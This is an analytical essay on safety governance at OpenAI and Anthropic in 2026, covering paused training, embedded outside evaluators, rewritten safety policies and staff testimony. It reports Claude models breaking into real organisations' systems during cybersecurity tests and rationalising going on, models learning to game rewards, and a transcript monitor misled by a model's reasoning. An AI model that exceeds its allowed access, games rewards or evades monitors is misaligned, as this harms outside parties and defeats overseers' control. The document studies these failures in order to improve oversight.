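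OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and paused other training for two weeks. The usual summary, that it stopped a huge training run because of a Critical rating, slightly oversimplifies this. Fortune writes that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk, but the company's own wording on 7 August was weaker. If the two-week pause had ended by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before staff had reached their conclusion about Astra. Either the pause was not yet over when OpenAI announced it, or something else had prompted it.

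The Hugging Face break-in is the obvious candidate for the main reason behind the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that specific incident. But at a briefing the same day, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another incident like it. Perhaps both remarks were loosely phrased. If the break-in was the main reason, the pause is an example of the trial and error that Robinson criticises, but if the test results were the main reason, OpenAI caught a danger before it caused any harm.

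It is hard to say whether OpenAI fully complied with its framework. It continued some smaller training and kept using Astra internally under closer monitoring, so the pause was not complete. But the framework called for a pause so that the company could develop protections, and staff can hardly test protections without running a model. OpenAI could also have argued that a risk it merely could not rule out did not trigger the commitment. On balance, it seems to have followed the purpose of the rule and arguably did more than the wording required.

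Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework that month, which makes it harder to predict what will happen next time. The rewrite could improve the rules, since staff had just learned how the old ones worked in practice, but it could also move the threshold after a valuable model had come close to it. NASA engineers kept the launch constraint on paper while the question they asked about it became easier to satisfy. A published rewrite would at least let outsiders compare the old text with the new one.

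OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The source is the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage that does not represent the OECD's views. People doing this work inside product and research teams may influence daily decisions more than a separate team would. But responsible-AI staff at other companies lost contacts and unwritten knowledge whenever their employers reorganised them, and the same could happen at OpenAI.

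The launch that OpenAI shelved around 1 October, in the same week as Robinson's essay, is a second piece of contrary evidence. Constantin reports that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had failed the company's own safety tests, while Talk 650 KSTE's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes the launch as delayed. The decision is hard to reconcile with a company that launches whatever is ready. But it does not show that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise to listen to testers' impressions, because this time the model had failed a test.

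By early December, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was OpenAI's strongest public model. The developers may have fixed what was wrong, added protections around the model or changed the tests. Each would justify a different amount of confidence. Someone who had been at OpenAI that autumn could have found out which of these had happened.

### Four embedded assessors

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in a statement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine how models work. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

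University researchers who study software companies usually accept similar restrictions, and a short delay can be sensible if an assessor has found a weakness that hackers could use. But an assessment of a model is most useful before launch, when someone can still act on it, and a delay of even a few weeks could postpone publication until afterwards. Launch dates and disagreements between staff are also likely to count as confidential, although an outsider would need to know about them to judge schedule pressure.

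The agreed scope could matter even more than the publication rules. All four organisations specialise in studying AI systems rather than the people who build them. An assessor allowed to examine only a model could discover that it flatters users, but not that testers had said so a week earlier. To learn that and report it, an assessor would need to attend the meeting where staff weigh the testers' doubts against the good results, and have permission to describe it.

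## Anthropic: test set-ups, safety commitments and staff judgement

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that staff believed had no internet access. The company published three statements over six weeks about what had gone wrong, and corrected the first in the last. That makes them more useful than most company reports, although they are still Anthropic's own account.

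### A test that everyone thought was sealed

In each test, staff gave a model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve hidden information. The models ran without their usual safeguards, which was safe only if they could not reach anything real. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments, and Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

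The test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and reports that neither company knew about the open connection. It does not explain what each company had understood. Perhaps Anthropic assumed that Irregular had blocked internet access, while Irregular assumed that Anthropic wanted it left open.

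This gap between work as imagined and work as done differs from the ones fieldworkers found in hospitals, where nurses who scanned a copied bar code knew they were doing it. Anthropic's staff did not know that their tests were connected to the internet, so if an interviewer had asked about it, they would have answered wrongly in good faith.

The earliest known incident happened in January, but staff found none of the incidents until July. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had time to step in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Staff monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

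That spring the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused most new features. But in this effort it overlooked tests, especially those in other companies' environments. Each company may have left the problem to the other, as in the supply chains that Widder and Nafus described.

Anthropic's staff began checking test runs for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. They started on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. The evidence had been in the company's records for months, much as Uber had camera footage of its safety drivers that supervisors rarely watched.

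In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents, staff found more tests that had been online, including a fourth incident that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Staff found the fourth incident because they were preparing records for an outsider, which is a good argument for outside investigation even before the investigator has found anything.

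Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company regretted relying on the models' written reasoning and said it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. Interview studies carry the same risk when they rely on people's accounts of their own reasoning.

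Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

Most of Anthropic's remedies change the test environment, which Rae and Provan would call physical safety work. Tests now run without internet access by default, and someone has to verify this before each one. A live monitor blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers also have to confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible one is more likely to look for a way out.

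Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. This is the smallest change and may be one of the best, because the instruction still applies if someone sets up the environment wrongly, whereas the old statement would be false.

Some of the new monitoring is less certain to work. In Anthropic's trials, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But one type of monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

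### Broken rules and rewritten ones

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company introduced it in September 2023, it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which includes four shortfalls that the company reported in October 2024, after a year under the first version. Set beside two later changes, they look like this:

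| Date | Shortfall or change | Anthropic's explanation | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Staff finished a round of tests three days late | The extra time improved the tests | A missed deadline, disclosed later |
| October 2024 | Staff replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy | The new tests were stronger and the rule was ambiguous | A workaround |
| October 2024 | Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | The risk of seriously underestimating the model was low | A plain shortfall |
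| October 2024 | Staff had not designed one set of tests to establish the required safety margin | No technique could predict the margin confidently | A workaround for an unworkable rule |
| May 2025 | The company removed some threats from insiders from a security standard | It was a minor revision | An open revision |
| February 2026 | The company rewrote the whole policy | Parts of the old approach had not worked | An open revision |

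None of these was a waiver in the NASA sense, since Anthropic does not mention anyone authorising an exception in advance. The 2024 shortfalls were small, and the company probably could have kept quiet about them. Its remedies mostly moved the rules closer to what staff had been doing. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The schedule pressure was unusual because the deadline came from a safety rule.

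Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. These aims are in tension because a flexible rule is harder to break. The log contains no similar list of shortfalls between October 2024 and May 2026. Staff may have followed the policy more closely, or the policy may have contained fewer requirements that they could clearly violate.

The May 2025 change is harder to classify. The security standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, so it was not a workaround. But the company first put the standard into effect that same month, and relaxing a requirement just before having to meet it looks convenient, even if the reasons are good.

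### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

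Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for replacing this approach. First, the danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so staff could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have helped, but stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, the company thought that one developer alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards.

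The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's detailed safety goals are public but not binding, and the company promises to grade its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

In defence of this change, Anthropic points out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. That would have looked better on paper but given outsiders less information. The new policy requires the risk reports to address gaps between the company's own measures and those it recommends for the industry.

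But anyone who relied on the old promise has a reasonable complaint. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing is expensive and competitors keep going, and Anthropic changed its commitment before reaching the levels where it expected those conditions. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to. Any company has that freedom, so this is a much weaker assurance than a commitment to pause. At NASA, the booster manager's waivers at least left a constraint on paper with each exception recorded against it, whereas a company that removes a rule no longer has exceptions to record.

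Outsiders also have to keep up with the revisions. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic helps by publishing marked-up comparisons for many of the changes. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, gained the power to request outside review of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Staff can also ask informally whether something might violate the policy, which could help someone whose doubt is too vague for a formal report.

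### Asking the people who use the model

One of the policy's danger levels concerns how much AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic used to rely mainly on tests to show that a model had not reached this level, but its models now do so well on most of the tests that the scores no longer help. In February 2026, the company said that ruling out the level for Claude Opus 4.6 now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

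METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the conclusion about this model rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the risk. Sixteen people is a small group, and staff who answer that the model has crossed a danger level may create a great deal of work for their employer. A survey is still a sensible way to collect some of the things that staff presumably knew and no test measured, such as how often they had to rescue the model from a bad idea.

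People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. A critic quoted in *wunan's shortform* discusses a system card in which heavy users of a model typically reported that it doubled their productivity, with an average above threefold. The critic suspected these figures were inflated. If they were, the survey exaggerated the danger on that question, so the bias does not always favour the company.

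Thiokol's managers had set aside Boisjoly's warning because he could not quantify it. Anthropic used judgements that were also hard to check, but as part of its case that a model had not reached a danger level. The cases differ because Anthropic was open about the weakness and, as an extra precaution, wrote the report on sabotage risk that it would have had to write if the model had reached that level. Even so, a company should need better evidence for reassurance than for a warning, and here Anthropic had little except opinion.

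METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but disagrees about where Anthropic's early warning threshold lies and considers it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Both sides had seen the evidence, so their disagreement supports the company's complaint that its thresholds are ambiguous. It is also a reason not to let the company alone decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

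### Supervising work that someone else has done

For its December 2025 study *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, held 53 long interviews and analysed records of how staff used Claude to write code. Most respondents used Claude constantly but thought they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. They checked the rest, especially when a mistake would matter.

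Some staff worried that they were losing the skills they needed for this checking. The study calls this a "paradox of supervision", because people learn to spot bad code largely by writing code, and staff were writing less of it. A few did some tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Staff also asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, and one senior engineer was sorry that junior people came by less often.

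That last finding may matter for safety, because Harry Collins's laser builders learned through conversation what nobody had written down. A junior engineer who asks Claude instead of a senior colleague may get a better answer, but will not hear about the fault that colleague happened to see last week.

The study cannot show whether anyone's skills had declined, because it relied on employees describing themselves to researchers from their own company. It also describes an early stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, so engineers had even more to supervise and less chance to practise.

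### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, the day before the company published its third statement on the test incidents. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes seriously enough. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

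Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing on.

His testimony has unusual strengths, since he spoke under his own name and left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held some in OpenAI. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he is a better witness to how colleagues talked about the race than to how the company's checks had changed over time.

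Two senior colleagues supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff believed AI could kill everyone, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither was giving the company's official position.

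In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to slow frontier development across the industry, which included admitting outside evaluators to the company. He did not offer to stop building in the meantime. His position is consistent if Anthropic would make the world safer by staying in the race, but employees at every competing laboratory can tell themselves the same about their own. Nolan reports that Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public and hoped to do so as early as mid-October.

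Anthropic's own account of the previous spring is better evidence of how haste affected its work. Reinforcement learning trains models on large collections of practice tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Staff were producing these tasks faster than the company could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms.

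Anthropic does not report how many warnings reviewers dismissed, or why. Reviewers with a long queue might easily come to expect the next warning to be false too, which would be an early form of the normalization of deviance. The company suspects, but has not established, that flawed tasks contributed to the models' behaviour in the cybersecurity tests.

But the company did slow down. In February it threw away three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to the practice tasks for about a month while staff rebuilt the system and checked what was already in use. They found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and put those back only once they had fixed them. These decisions came before the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, so public embarrassment does not explain them.

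### Six evaluators with desks

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for decisions whose details it cannot publish because they could help malicious users or competitors.

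*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can, however, require it to remove confidential information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the first large assessment under high access, in which a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

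METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a smaller review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under an older, stricter agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Even so, the company removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, mostly to wording. But they had seen only the company's internal report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal. Evaluators with more access have more to publish that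 is worthwhile, but the company will also want more of it removed.

Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The objection about authority is the stronger one, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI laboratory employees. Such ties are a conflict of interest for an auditor, but an ethnographer would expect to form them.

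The METR team could learn much that an ethnographer would want to know. Embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan are also meant to verify that a company follows its own safety practices, whereas the announced specialities of OpenAI's assessors all concern models. In its separate investigation of the test incidents, METR may speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. It could ask them what Anthropic and Irregular each thought the other was doing.

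Evaluators start with a question, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, and interview people to help answer it. An ethnographer would spend months with the staff who review practice tasks, watching them decide which warnings to dismiss, before settling on a question.
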